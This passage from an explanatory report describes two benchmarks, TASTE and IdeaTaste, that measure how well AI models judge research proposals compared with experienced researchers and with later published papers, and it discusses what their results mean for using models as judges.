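Judging research proposals also takes taste, because nobody knows in advance which project will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two experiment proposals they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores, and the test kept only the judgements they were strongly confident in. An experienced researcher would match these judgements an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time.

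The margin of error on that 60% is about ten points either way with 92 pairs, so the model may have done little better than guessing. Baig and colleagues built the test because automating safety research would require models to evaluate ideas as well as carry them out. A pairwise reward from such a judge would give a policy little reliable guidance about which proposals are good.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) replaces individual choices with a very large reference set. It compares a model's proposals, as a group, with the papers that a research community later publishes. Unlike a test that grades one proposal at a time, this can reveal that a model keeps suggesting the same project. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, the models' proposals fell well short of matching the published papers.

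A measure of this kind could penalize originality, since an idea nobody else pursued counts against the model. But experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them gave the lowest ratings to machine-written ones with no human counterpart. The models came closest to human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success, so a judge that rewards polish would miss most of that gap.
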